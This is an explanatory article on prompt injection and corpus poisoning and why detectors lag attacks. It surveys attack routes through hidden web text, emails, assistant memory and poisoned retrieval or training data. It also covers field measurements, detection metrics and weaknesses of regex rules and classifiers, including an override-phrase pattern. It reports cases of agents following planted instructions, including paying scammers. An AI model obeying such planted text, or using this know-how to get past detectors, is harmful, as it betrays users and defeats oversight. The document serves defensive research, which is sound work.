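# Why detection of prompt injection and corpus poisoning trails attack research

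## Prompt injection, corpus poisoning and how a detector is judged

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's or developer's. Corpus poisoning means planting documents in a retrieval collection or training set to change a model's answers or behaviour. Both attacks can reach an AI system through outside material, such as web pages, emails, shared files or scraped training text. Security teams try to catch them with detectors, which are programs that examine an input, or some trace it leaves in the system, and flag what looks like an attack. So far, published attacks have advanced faster than detectors.

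### Why planted text works

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one until it has produced an answer. An application built on such a model usually gives it the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any documents relevant to the request. The application joins these end to end into what Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, call "a single stream of text", and the model cannot reliably distinguish which part came from which source.

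Older technologies had a similar flaw, and engineers removed it. The telephone network once carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so whistling could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how Signaling System 7, a 1980s standard, ended this by moving control signals to a separate channel. Databases had SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing in advance which part is the command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, 2025), David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because they have no separate internal category of "data" to enforce.

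Developers label the text they give chat models with role tags, which mark whether a passage comes from the system, the user or a tool, and training teaches the models to give tool output less authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats these labels as useful but not as a hard security boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer an explanation. They trained small classifiers to estimate, from a model's internal activations, which role the model assigns to each token, using identical text under every tag so that only the tag differed. In a short test conversation, passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85% under the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% when the researchers wrapped everything in a user's tags, so the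 wording mattered more than the tags. That was one conversation in one model, but in tests on other models, text in a user's style also registered mostly as user text when it was under a tool's tag.

### The kinds of attack

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), calls an injection direct when the attacker is the system's main user, such as a customer who talks a shop's chatbot out of the refund rules. This overlaps with jailbreaking, in which users try to defeat the restrictions a model's designer has set. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses "prompt injection" only for cases where a bad actor diverts the system from what its user wants.

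An indirect prompt injection is placed in content the model reads while working, so the attacker doesn't need direct access to the system. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the application.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems fetch passages from a document collection and give them to the model with the question. For example, a staff assistant might look up the travel policy before answering a question about hotel limits. An attacker can poison the collection by planting texts in it. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which planted texts lead a system to name Tim Cook as the chief executive of OpenAI. NIST classifies this as indirect prompt injection, and the two overlap, but a poisoned document can work with just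 a false statement and no instructions, in which case a detector that looks for instructions would miss it.

Poisoning a training set happens earlier. An attacker might buy some of the web domains on a published list of training pages and replace their content before developers download it. This can create a backdoor, a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a trigger is present. For example, the model might refuse dangerous requests unless the prompt contains a certain phrase. Deleting the poisoned page after training does not undo the effect, which is already in the model's weights.

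### The path of one document

Suppose an attacker publishes a web page about a hotel, with a hidden passage meant to make any AI assistant that reads it forward the user's booking emails to a stranger. When the page is published, the defender has nothing to inspect unless the publisher attached provenance, a record of the document's origin and later changes that is bound to the document.

When a crawler then downloads the page, a detector has the raw file, its address and the download time, but not the questions people will later ask. It can look for text that human visitors would miss, such as white-on-white lettering and non-printing characters, which Microsoft (2025) lists among common hiding methods. If the crawl feeds a training set, this is also nearly the last chance to examine the page itself. NIST recommends that dataset publishers post cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that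 change if the file changes, so that a downloader can detect a swapped page. It adds that finding poisoned items in a large corpus may be very difficult.

If the page goes into a retrieval collection instead, the system cuts it into passages and indexes each one as an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. A detector can now compare the passage with its neighbours and look for odd clusters or contradictions. When a user asks a question, the retriever embeds the question as well and picks the closest passages. Zhang and colleagues write the whole process as

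R = LLM(p, q, E_K(q, D))

where q is the question, D the collection, E_K(q, D) the K passages closest to the question, p the system's own prompt and R the answer. The formula shows what a poisoner has to achieve. The planted text must rank among the top K for the question, and it must then sway the model against whatever else is there. Retrieval is also the first moment at which a detector can compare the passages with the question.

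Next, the application assembles the prompt. Many commercial and open detectors run just before this step, between the tools and the agent (a model that can call tools such as email or a browser). *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the detector screens each tool output and the system either drops a flagged output or stops to ask a person. These detectors often read little beyond the text about to enter the prompt. Only one of the fifteen that Liu tested could take the user's request as input, so the others could not check whether an instruction fitted the task.

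Once the model starts computing, an activation probe can look for signs of an attack. The probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations instead of the text. This requires access to the model's internals, which an operator running an open-weight model has and a customer of a hosted one generally lacks. Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared five methods of this type in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*. Four produce a score before the model writes anything, so they could block the answer. The fifth also uses activations from the response, so it can only support monitoring or delayed intervention.

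The last stage is the output and the tool call, where a detector can examine the proposed action itself, in this case an email to an unknown address. The evidence is most concrete at this stage, but very little time is left to act on it. Microsoft's guidance for developers suggests watching for departures from the planned steps and having a separate "critic" agent audit inputs and outputs. A canary, a planted secret or decoy that no legitimate task needs, can also raise the alarm if it appears in an outgoing message. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers will probably need several tries to get an injection right.

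### Scores, thresholds and a worked example

Most detectors give each input a score and flag inputs that score above a threshold chosen by the operator. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share that it doesn't. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks. The operating point is the chosen threshold together with the recall and FPR it gives in use.

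A hypothetical detector scores 100 attacks and 100 harmless inputs. It scores 20 of the attacks at 0.9 and the other 80 at 0.6. It scores 94 of the harmless inputs at 0.2, five at 0.7 and one at 0.95.

| Threshold | Attacks flagged (of 100) | Harmless inputs flagged (of 100) | Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | 1 | 20% | 1% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 6 | 100% | 6% | 94% |

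The values in the precision column are inflated because half of these inputs are attacks. At the same operating points, precision is far lower where attacks are rare.

AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless input; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. In the example, the 20 high-scoring attacks each outrank 99 harmless inputs and the other 80 each outrank 94, so AUROC is (20 × 99 + 80 × 94) / 10,000 = 0.95. This value doesn't depend on the threshold the operator picks. An operator who can tolerate only 1% false alarms has to use the threshold in the upper row, and misses four attacks in five despite the high AUROC.

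Real detectors can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks at a low false-positive rate. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal signals. They fixed a false-positive budget α and set the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of the scores for harmless prompts. With a 5% budget, for example, one harmless prompt in twenty scores above the threshold. Against one family of jailbreaks, a detector had an AUROC of 0.942 on Llama-2 but caught only 11.4% of the attacks. On Llama-3, its AUROC was 0.918 and it caught 0.2%. The attacks' scores were bunched just below the threshold, so on Llama-2, letting the measured false-positive rate rise from 5.4% to 7.6% increased recall from 11.4% to 100%.

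Detectors built for prompt injection show the same gap. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested several on 47,611 examples in *From Detection to Decision*. Jev, a commercial model designed to output usable probabilities, reached an AUROC of 0.871 but missed 64.9% of attacks at the default threshold of 0.5, with a false-positive rate of 4.8%. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 12.5% of attacks. The mixture of examples was deliberately difficult and 88% were attacks, so the figures do not predict performance in any particular product, but they show that a detector with a respectable AUROC can still miss most attacks at a low false-positive rate. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore reports AUROC alongside recall at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

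A false-positive rate also depends on which harmless inputs the tester used. When Tehabsim and colleagues set a 5% threshold on curated prompts and then applied it to prompts from real users, the detector's false-positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. The rate also depends on what counts as one input. Liu found that the detector PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs in a set of simulated office and banking tasks, including a confirmation that a password had been updated. Because one task produces several outputs, those flags would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. Long documents create the same problem when a detector splits them into windows and flags the whole document if it flags any window. If the false-positive rate per window is p and the N windows are treated as independent, the rate per document is 1 − (1 − p)^N. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026)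 calculates that a 1% rate per window becomes 98% per document for a 2,000-word document of 402 windows. The detector in that work kept an AUROC of 0.9978 at this length, but its false-positive rate at a fixed threshold rose.

### Catching an attack and stopping its effect

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches their goal, whereas recall is the share of injections that a detector flags, including those that would have failed. Gupta and Tembey tested 2,000 injections on one model, and 800 succeeded, in a collection they had strengthened with variants known to work. A detector that flagged only the other 1,200 would have 60% recall but would stop none of the attacks that succeeded.

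The rate also depends heavily on the attacker. Hines and colleagues found that spotlighting, which marks outside text so that a model can distinguish it from instructions, cut attack success from above 50% to below 2%. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks on spotlighting succeeded as little as 1% of the time with a benchmark's fixed attacks, but above 95% with an adaptive attack, which is revised in response to the defence it faces.

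In ordinary computer security, detection engineering is the work of writing, testing, tuning, deploying and retiring the rules and models that flag attacks. Its basic product is the detection pattern, a rule or learned boundary that marks an input as suspicious. A rule in Sigma, a widely used format, specifies the logs it needs and the conditions that trigger it. *Sigma-Hunter* (2026) points out that a report of a new attack does not supply such a rule, so an analyst still has to work out which logs would show the behaviour, which values to match and how to avoid flagging normal activity.

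*How It's Made* (Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi, 2026) describes how engineers write detection rules for network traffic. They start from samples of malicious and benign traffic, test the rule on both, run it over historical benign data and then release it in stages. They judge it by coverage and specificity, which are similar to recall and a low false-positive rate. In the paper's workshops, sixty participants wrote 3,146 valid rules this way but had trouble writing ones that worked beyond the tests they could see.

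Microsoft treats detection as one of three kinds of defence, alongside preventing injections and preventing their impact, and does not rely on blocking every injection. It also distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which rule out a particular outcome by design. After a researcher showed that injected text could leak private data through the web address of an image, the company blocked that route deterministically. David C similarly favours giving a model that handles a stranger's email no more privileges than the stranger has. These limits hold even if nobody recognises the planted text, but the operator may then not learn that an attack took place, which is one reason to run detectors as well.

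## Published attacks compared with attacks found in use

Researchers wrote most of the attacks in the detector tests described so far. Since late 2025, several teams have searched for injections that other people have planted in web pages, emails and links. They have found thousands, but few are as capable as the attacks in research papers. How good a detector has to be depends partly on which kind of attack its operator expects.

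### Dates of first publication and first use

Research on indirect prompt injection goes back to at least 2023, when Kai Greshake and colleagues published a paper on using it against real applications. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper, machine-learning detectors from 2024 and 2025, and a 2024 paper on manipulating retrieval-augmented applications.

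Clearly malicious use came later. In June 2025, Check Point Research described malware containing a message that told AI-based security tools to report no malware (IT Brew, *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks*). Microsoft (2026) described in February how companies were planting instructions in assistant memory, the facts and preferences an AI assistant keeps between conversations. At the same time, it published search queries for finding the links that planted them.

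| Attack class | First publication | First documented malicious use | First widely available detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | 2023 | June 2025, in malware | Open (research detectors by 2024) |
| Poisoned assistant memory | Open | Open (promotional use by February 2026) | February 2026, as search queries for Microsoft customers |
| Retrieval poisoning | 2024 or earlier | Open | Open |
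| Training-set poisoning | Open | Open | Open |

The dates are the earliest in the works just named, so the actual first cases may be earlier. "Open" means the date has not yet been established. Someone may already have poisoned a retrieval collection or a training set for gain, and a detector may already exist.

Field studies provide little of the missing evidence on corpus poisoning because they search for text that addresses an AI system, and a poisoned document need not contain any.

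Less harmful planted instructions were already common before June 2025. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of pages on which they had found injections in October 2025. Of the 8,620 pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time.

### Searches of the public web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of 2–3 billion web pages each month. Simple searches returned mostly harmless pages, such as research papers and security blogs that quote injections to explain them. So after searching for well-known injection phrases, Google had its Gemini model judge whether each passage looked out of place on its page, and then had people review the results.

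Many of the remaining injections were pranks, such as invisible text asking an assistant to change its tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to add context or promote their business, and others wanted to keep AI systems away. One of these tried to send them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections were designed to steal data or delete the files of anyone using an AI assistant. Google thought these were mostly experiments or pranks by individuals, and it saw no significant use of the data-stealing prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

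Google also repeated the search on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It did not publish the counts, so the number of extra pages is unknown.

Khodayari and colleagues did publish counts. They searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases. They had collected these from earlier research and incident reports and added variants with alternative wordings. They considered machine-learning detectors but judged that these would need too much computation for so many pages. Two reviewers then checked the matches, partly by labelling similar cases as a group. They rejected 57% and kept 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-facing servers, supplied further cases, bringing the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722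 pages.

About 70% of the injections were in parts of a response that browsers don't display, such as HTML comments, metadata and the headers that a server sends ahead of the page. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had put 81% of the injections on their own sites. Visitors' comments and posts accounted for under 2%.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or corrupt the AI system's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
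| Restrict reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The rows add up to more than the total because the reviewers could give an injection several labels. Many of the injections are part of a dispute between website owners and the companies whose software reads their pages. Apart from the 13 attempts to steal data, the most dangerous injections are probably the 157, counted under disruption, that tried to make an AI system run harmful commands.

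Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work. They chose 100 distinct injections at random and asked 13 models to summarise the page containing each one. Each model received each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs, and the researchers inspected every answer by hand. The models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%.

The form of the page mattered more than the size of the model. When the researchers reduced pages to plain text, models followed the injection 3.9% of the time, and small models 8%. The rate was 1.1% for HTML, 1.1% for a structured snapshot of the displayed page and 0.2% for the raw server response. The researchers attribute this to markup, which shows a model that the text was hidden, whereas plain text makes it look like ordinary content. Length also explains part of the difference, because about a quarter of the raw-response runs ended in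 an error when the input was too long for the model. The closed-source models pointed out the injection in 25% of their runs and the small models in 5%, but in six runs a model recognised the injection and still followed it.

These were single summaries by models without tools, so the figures don't measure how often an agent that can send email or spend money would go wrong.

### Scams and attempted theft

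Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, works from the company's own security telemetry and reports more serious cases. In December 2025 it reported that a scam page selling "military glasses" contained hidden instructions for AI ad reviewers to approve the page. The page made 24 injection attempts, hidden and encoded in different ways so that one might get through if a filter caught the others. Palo Alto Networks believes this was the first reported case of its kind, but it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad reviewer in actual use.

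The team catalogued 22 techniques from its detections. Some hide the text from people, for example by making the lettering invisible or placing it inside markup. Others evade scanners, such as a script that assembles the instruction after the page loads, so a scanner that reads only the original file misses it. The wording varied less, and 85.2% of cases relied on social engineering such as a false claim of authority. The most common aim was to make the AI system produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%).

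Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 had little evidence of which attacks succeeded, so it graded severity by intent. One of its critical cases is a hidden instruction on a website for AI systems to delete their database, which would have no effect unless an agent able to do so read and followed it. Google found similar destructive text and thought it unlikely to succeed. This difference in grading partly explains why Palo Alto Networks writes that attackers are "actively" weaponising injection while Google writes of experiments and pranks.

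The same few examples may also be appearing in more than one report. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten payloads that the security company Forcepoint published in April 2026, including one meant to make an agent send $5,000 through a PayPal link. Palo Alto Networks describes an injection with the same sum and payment service. Forcepoint saw templates shared across several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tooling, but neither it nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026).

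In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) described a more developed scam, in which websites found by the security company Zscaler tried to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. One site offered a software library for download and hid step-by-step instructions for paying a small licence fee. Zscaler tested the site on an agent with browsing and payment tools, running 26 models in turn, and four of them paid, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. The attacker's wallet had received some money, but no payment matched the licence fee, so there is no sign that the scam had worked on a real user's agent.

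Zscaler's result of four models in 26 isn't directly comparable with the 1.6% of runs in the summarisation test, because Zscaler used one page and counted models rather than runs. It does show that an injection planted by a real attacker can make some current agents spend money.

### Email, assistant memory and social platforms

Common Crawl doesn't hold private email and skips most social media, so measuring attacks there requires other sources. Microsoft reviewed 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 real businesses, that tried to influence an assistant's memory. The prompts were usually behind a button offering an AI summary of a page. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in, asking it to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. Free tools had made these buttons easy to add. Microsoft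 reports that the results varied between assistants and over time, but gives no success rate.

Another Microsoft investigation shows that a rise in alerts for a prompt injection technique can have a different cause. The company had written a signature for invisible Unicode characters, which can carry instructions that a model reads and a person cannot see. The signature flagged about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and over 1.3 million the next day, according to The News International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (2026). Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026), in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, explain that phishers were using the characters to break up words that email filters look for. The sampled messages contained no instructions to an AI system, and this phishing pattern made up roughly 96% of the flagged volume,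 as ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns* reports.

In October 2026 the security company Barracuda described a real phishing email containing a prompt injection, hidden text that could make an assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent in its summary. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*.

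Sublime Security, an email security company, found a related trick in which phishers hide long, harmless text in a message, in one case a whole romance novel, so that an AI filter will classify the message as safe. Such a message contains no instruction for a detector to find. One of the company's engineers told IT Brew about a few dozen unique cases in one week, but had not seen the trick work.

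Injected text has continued to appear in malware since Check Point's report. By September 2026, a Russia-aligned group had put such text in a malicious script to interfere with AI-assisted code analysis, according to The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026).

Social media is the least measured channel, and Google left it for a separate study. Keane (2026), a master's student, counted 13,799 injections among 137,014 items (10%) on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, in *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*. However, the paper's rate for a smaller first sample does not match the counts reported for that sample. A site where the users are AI agents is also a poor guide to networks where people post.

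### How far detectors and attackers trail the research

Researchers had published some detectors for indirect injection by 2024, about a year after the Greshake paper, so work on detection doesn't seem to have started late. The detectors lag in what they catch. For example, the commercial detector that Lan and colleagues tested missed most attacks at its default threshold. Cost is also a problem in field studies. Khodayari and colleagues could not afford to run the better detectors across a web archive, so they went back to matching phrases.

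Observed attackers trail the research too. The malware that Check Point described came about two years after the Greshake paper, and the methods in use are still simple. Of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, 99% were attempts to replace the model's task outright. Google's explanation is that injection used to be difficult and brought little reward, because even a compromised AI system often couldn't carry out a malicious action reliably. It expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

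There are some signs of growing interest in prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and a common standard for connecting models to tools rose 67% on 16 underground forums between February and August 2026. That figure combines all three topics, and talk about AI in general grew 45% on the same forums.

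Attackers can also reach agents by getting users to install harmful add-ons, in which case they may not need a clever injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* reports that the security company ESET examined public collections of "skills", small add-ons for AI agents, and that the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 in the first half of 2026.

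The lag varies by technique. The ad-review page already combined many kinds of concealment and encoding in 2025, though its basic request was crude.

### Whether simple rules are enough for now

If most injections in use are crude, simple detection patterns might stop most of them, even though those patterns would fail against the attacks in research papers. The best evidence for this comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who grouped their 15,387 injections into 363 templates and found that 54 of them covered 95% of cases. They suggest that defenders can gain a lot by targeting these templates first, and that invisibility may itself be a useful signal. Such rules also need little enough computation to run on billions of pages.

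The researchers found these injections by searching for 3,963 known phrases. Many of the phrases were variations on telling a model to disregard its instructions, so it was to be expected that nearly all the results did that. If the same pages had held another 10,000 injections in unfamiliar wording, the search would still have returned 15,387. The 95% is therefore a share of the injections the phrases could match, and doesn't show what share of all injections on the web a rule would catch. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound and list hidden meanings, disguised text, languages other than English and images among the things their method could miss.

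The studies' agreement isn't conclusive because they share a weakness. Google began with popular injection phrases and searched the same archive, and Forcepoint also used its telemetry to look for familiar phrases. A site can show its injection only to AI agents and give everyone else, including Common Crawl's crawler, an ordinary page, so searches of the archive would miss it.

Reading randomly chosen pages would be an independent check, but at eight known cases per million, a reviewer would have to read about 124,000 pages to find one. A different kind of detector can help. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language-model classifier as well as pattern matching to check pages that a browser agent had read, and new combinations of attack type, position and goal appeared in every quarter up to September 2026.

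Counting every copy of an injection also favours simple detection rules. One prank copied across 2,000 pages adds 2,000 to the total, while an injection written for a particular company's payment agent adds one, and only if a search finds it. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, 144 templates appeared only once. A rule written for the common templates could miss all 144 and lose almost no recall, but a targeted attack is more likely to be among those 144 than among the common templates.

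Rules that match known attack phrases are worth running because they take little compute and attackers do use those phrases. The field evidence doesn't show that these rules are enough, especially for an agent that can make payments or read private email, where one missed injection could do serious harm.

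## Pattern rules and text classifiers

Most deployed detectors judge a piece of text by its wording. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reviewed widely used open-source tools and found that each relies on some mix of hand-written pattern rules, small classifiers trained on examples of injections, and lookups that compare a text with stored attacks. Some operators instead ask a large language model whether the text contains an injection.

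### Regular-expression rules

A regular expression is a formula that describes a set of strings. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) prints several from a set of ten. One matches "ignore", followed by "previous", "all" or "prior", and then "instruction", "label" or "classification", singular or plural. That covers 18 phrases, in any capitalization and with any amount of space between the words. Another matches any word containing "reclassif", so it would also flag an analyst's legitimate note about reclassifying an alert.

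A rule engine usually tries to undo common disguises before matching. The one in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets and decodes formats such as Base64, which writes text as a string of unrelated-looking characters. It then makes four versions of the input, including one in lower case and one with repeated characters collapsed, and checks each against 93 expressions. Another 50 terms contribute to a risk score from 0 to 100. The engine flags the input if it recognises a type of injection or the score exceeds 50.

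How to respond to a match is a separate choice. The chatbot in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) can pass the input on with a warning, remove the matching words or refuse the whole input, depending on the confidence level of the match.

Analysts write pattern rules themselves after reading about attacks, rather than training a model on data. The main effort goes into keeping the list up to date. The rules run quickly, and an alert can include the rule that matched, which makes the alert easy to check.

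Pattern rules miss attacks whose wording isn't on their lists. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) collected 11,000 prompts that had each made a test chatbot reveal its hidden instructions, in eleven groups of 1,000. Three groups told the model in plain spelling to disregard its instructions, so they expected rules to catch about 27% of the total. The rules in Vigil, an open-source tool, caught only 24.8% because some prompts used a verb missing from the list. The phrase list in another tool, Rebuff, also counts partial matches and caught 33%, with no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts.

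Munirathinam's own rules did better on three outside benchmarks, catching 64.0%, 55.2% and 85.2% of attacks. The rates differ mostly because the benchmarks contain different mixes of attacks. The rules caught about 92% of open attempts to override instructions and about 99% of attempts to steal data, but only 35–45% of subtler instructions that contained no override words. On a fourth public collection, they missed nearly everything, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.033.

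Short rules also cause false alarms. In *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026), a rule containing "virus" fired on a question about 1990s computer viruses, and one containing "phishing" fired on a request for help with staff training.

### Small fine-tuned classifiers

A text classifier learns from examples to distinguish attacks from harmless text, instead of matching a list of phrases. Developers usually start with DeBERTa, a Microsoft language model that reads a whole passage at once and does not generate text. They add an output layer that produces one raw score per class, such as "benign" and "injection", and train the model on labelled texts until the right class tends to score highest. When the classifier is used, it receives the text as tokens and converts the raw scores to probabilities, and the application compares the attack probability with its threshold. Many of these models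 accept at most 512 tokens, roughly a page of text, so the application has to split longer documents.

Protect AI, a security company, trained its detector on 22 public datasets and on injections that it wrote using ideas from papers, security competitions and users. *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* reports an accuracy of 99.93% on the evaluation set used during training and 95.25% on 20,000 prompts from other datasets. On those 20,000 prompts, recall was 99.74% and precision was 91.59%. Those figures imply that the detector flagged about 9% of the harmless prompts. The company limits the detector to English and advises against using it on system prompts, the developer's standing instructions, because it produces false alarms on them.

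Other testers have run the same model on different attacks. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) used two public benchmarks, one of which hides injections in outside content. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* used injections in emails and tables. Where a test gives no false-positive rate, the approximate value below is calculated from its precision and recall.

| Test of Protect AI's detector | Attacks | Recall | FPR |
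|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Prompts from unfamiliar datasets | 99.7% | about 9% |
| Gakh and Bahsi | Requests to reveal hidden instructions | 98.6% | 5.0% |
| Li and Liu | Mixed, some in outside content | 48.6% | 13.8% |
| *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* | Injections in emails | 58% | about 25% |
| *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* | Injections in tables | 4% | about 25% |

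The detector is good at recognising attacks that look like a user's prompt but poor at finding an instruction inside a document, probably because most of its training examples were prompts. The 99.7% figure is therefore of little use to an operator who wants to screen web pages or spreadsheets.

A classifier's results also depend on its threshold. Gakh and Bahsi tested Protect AI's model inside two tools, LLM Guard and Vigil. LLM Guard fixes the threshold at 0.92, which gave a recall of 99.9% and a false-positive rate of 12.7%. Vigil lets the operator choose the threshold, and setting it to 0.999 gave a recall of 96.8% and a false-positive rate of 1.4%.

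Meta's Prompt Guard shows how much the training method can change recall at a strict threshold. The training data for version 2 combines harmless web text and user prompts with known injections and jailbreaks, attacks Meta generated, and attacks from testing earlier versions. Meta also added a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. The standard term, cross-entropy, penalises a low probability for the correct class. The added term penalises strongly negative energy on harmless prompts, which discourages the model from fitting its harmless training examples too closely. Energy is −log(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + …), where z₁, z₂ and so on are the raw class scores, so it is strongly negative when a raw score is very large.

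Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* compares the first and second versions on a private set of jailbreaks that were not in the training data. AUROC rose only from 0.987 to 0.998, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 21.2% to 97.5%. Checking 512 tokens takes 92 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU. A model with 22 million parameters takes 19 milliseconds and had a recall of 88.7%.

Meta also narrowed the detector's task. Version 1 had a separate "injection" label for text that might make a model follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it because it was too broad to be useful. Version 2 flags only text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. An instruction in a web page that simply adds a task can therefore be outside the detector's scope, even though an agent might follow it.

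### Over-defence

A classifier can learn any difference between its harmless and malicious examples, including a shallow one. If "ignore" is much more common in the attacks, the classifier may flag text for that word alone. Li and Liu use the term over-defence for flagging harmless text because it contains trigger words, meaning words common in attacks. For example, Protect AI's detector flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning, and its attention weights were concentrated on "ignore".

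To measure the problem, Li and Liu built a test called NotInject. They ranked words by frequency in a harmless collection and in an attack collection, and calculated for each word w

Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

where R_b is its rank among the harmless texts and R_m its rank among the attacks. A word that ranks 900th in harmless text but 20th in attacks would get 880, which makes it a likely trigger word. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, a third of them with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three. The researchers checked the sentences by hand.

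They also trained a detector, now called PIGuard, to avoid the problem. They first trained a DeBERTa classifier on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, mostly from 20 public datasets. Next they gave the classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so each one it flagged revealed a shortcut. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless sentences using random combinations of the flagged tokens, and the researchers added these sentences to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch.

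| Detector | Attacks flagged | Ordinary harmless texts passed | NotInject sentences passed | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, version 1 | 97.1% | 26.8% | 0.9% | 15 ms |
| Protect AI | 48.6% | 86.2% | 56.6% | 16 ms |
| Lakera Guard, commercial | 53.2% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 710 ms |
| PIGuard | 77.4% | 85.7% | 87.3% | 15 ms |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 79.1% | 90.8% | 86.7% | 7,907 ms |

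Trained without the extra sentences, the same classifier passed only 64.3% of NotInject and caught slightly fewer attacks. When the finished classifier was fine-tuned on the extra sentences rather than retrained from scratch, it passed only 68.1%, so the shortcut was hard to remove once the model had learned it.

Version 1 of Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* flagged nearly every NotInject sentence, possibly in part because its "injection" label is broad. Meta tells developers to move to version 2, but the older model's page still showed about 4.5 million downloads in September 2026.

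PIGuard's result on NotInject probably understates its false-alarm rate. One model generated both the test sentences and the extra training sentences by working one, two or three suspicious words into harmless text. Mozilla.ai's documentation for *PIGuard* gives a false-positive rate of 8.4% on NotInject and marks the figure as possibly contaminated, meaning that the detector may have seen the test material or something like it in training. PIGuard also flagged about 14% of the ordinary harmless texts in Li and Liu's own comparison, and about twice that share of the harmless tool outputs in Liu's 2026 test. The retraining reduced one cause of false alarms, but others remain.

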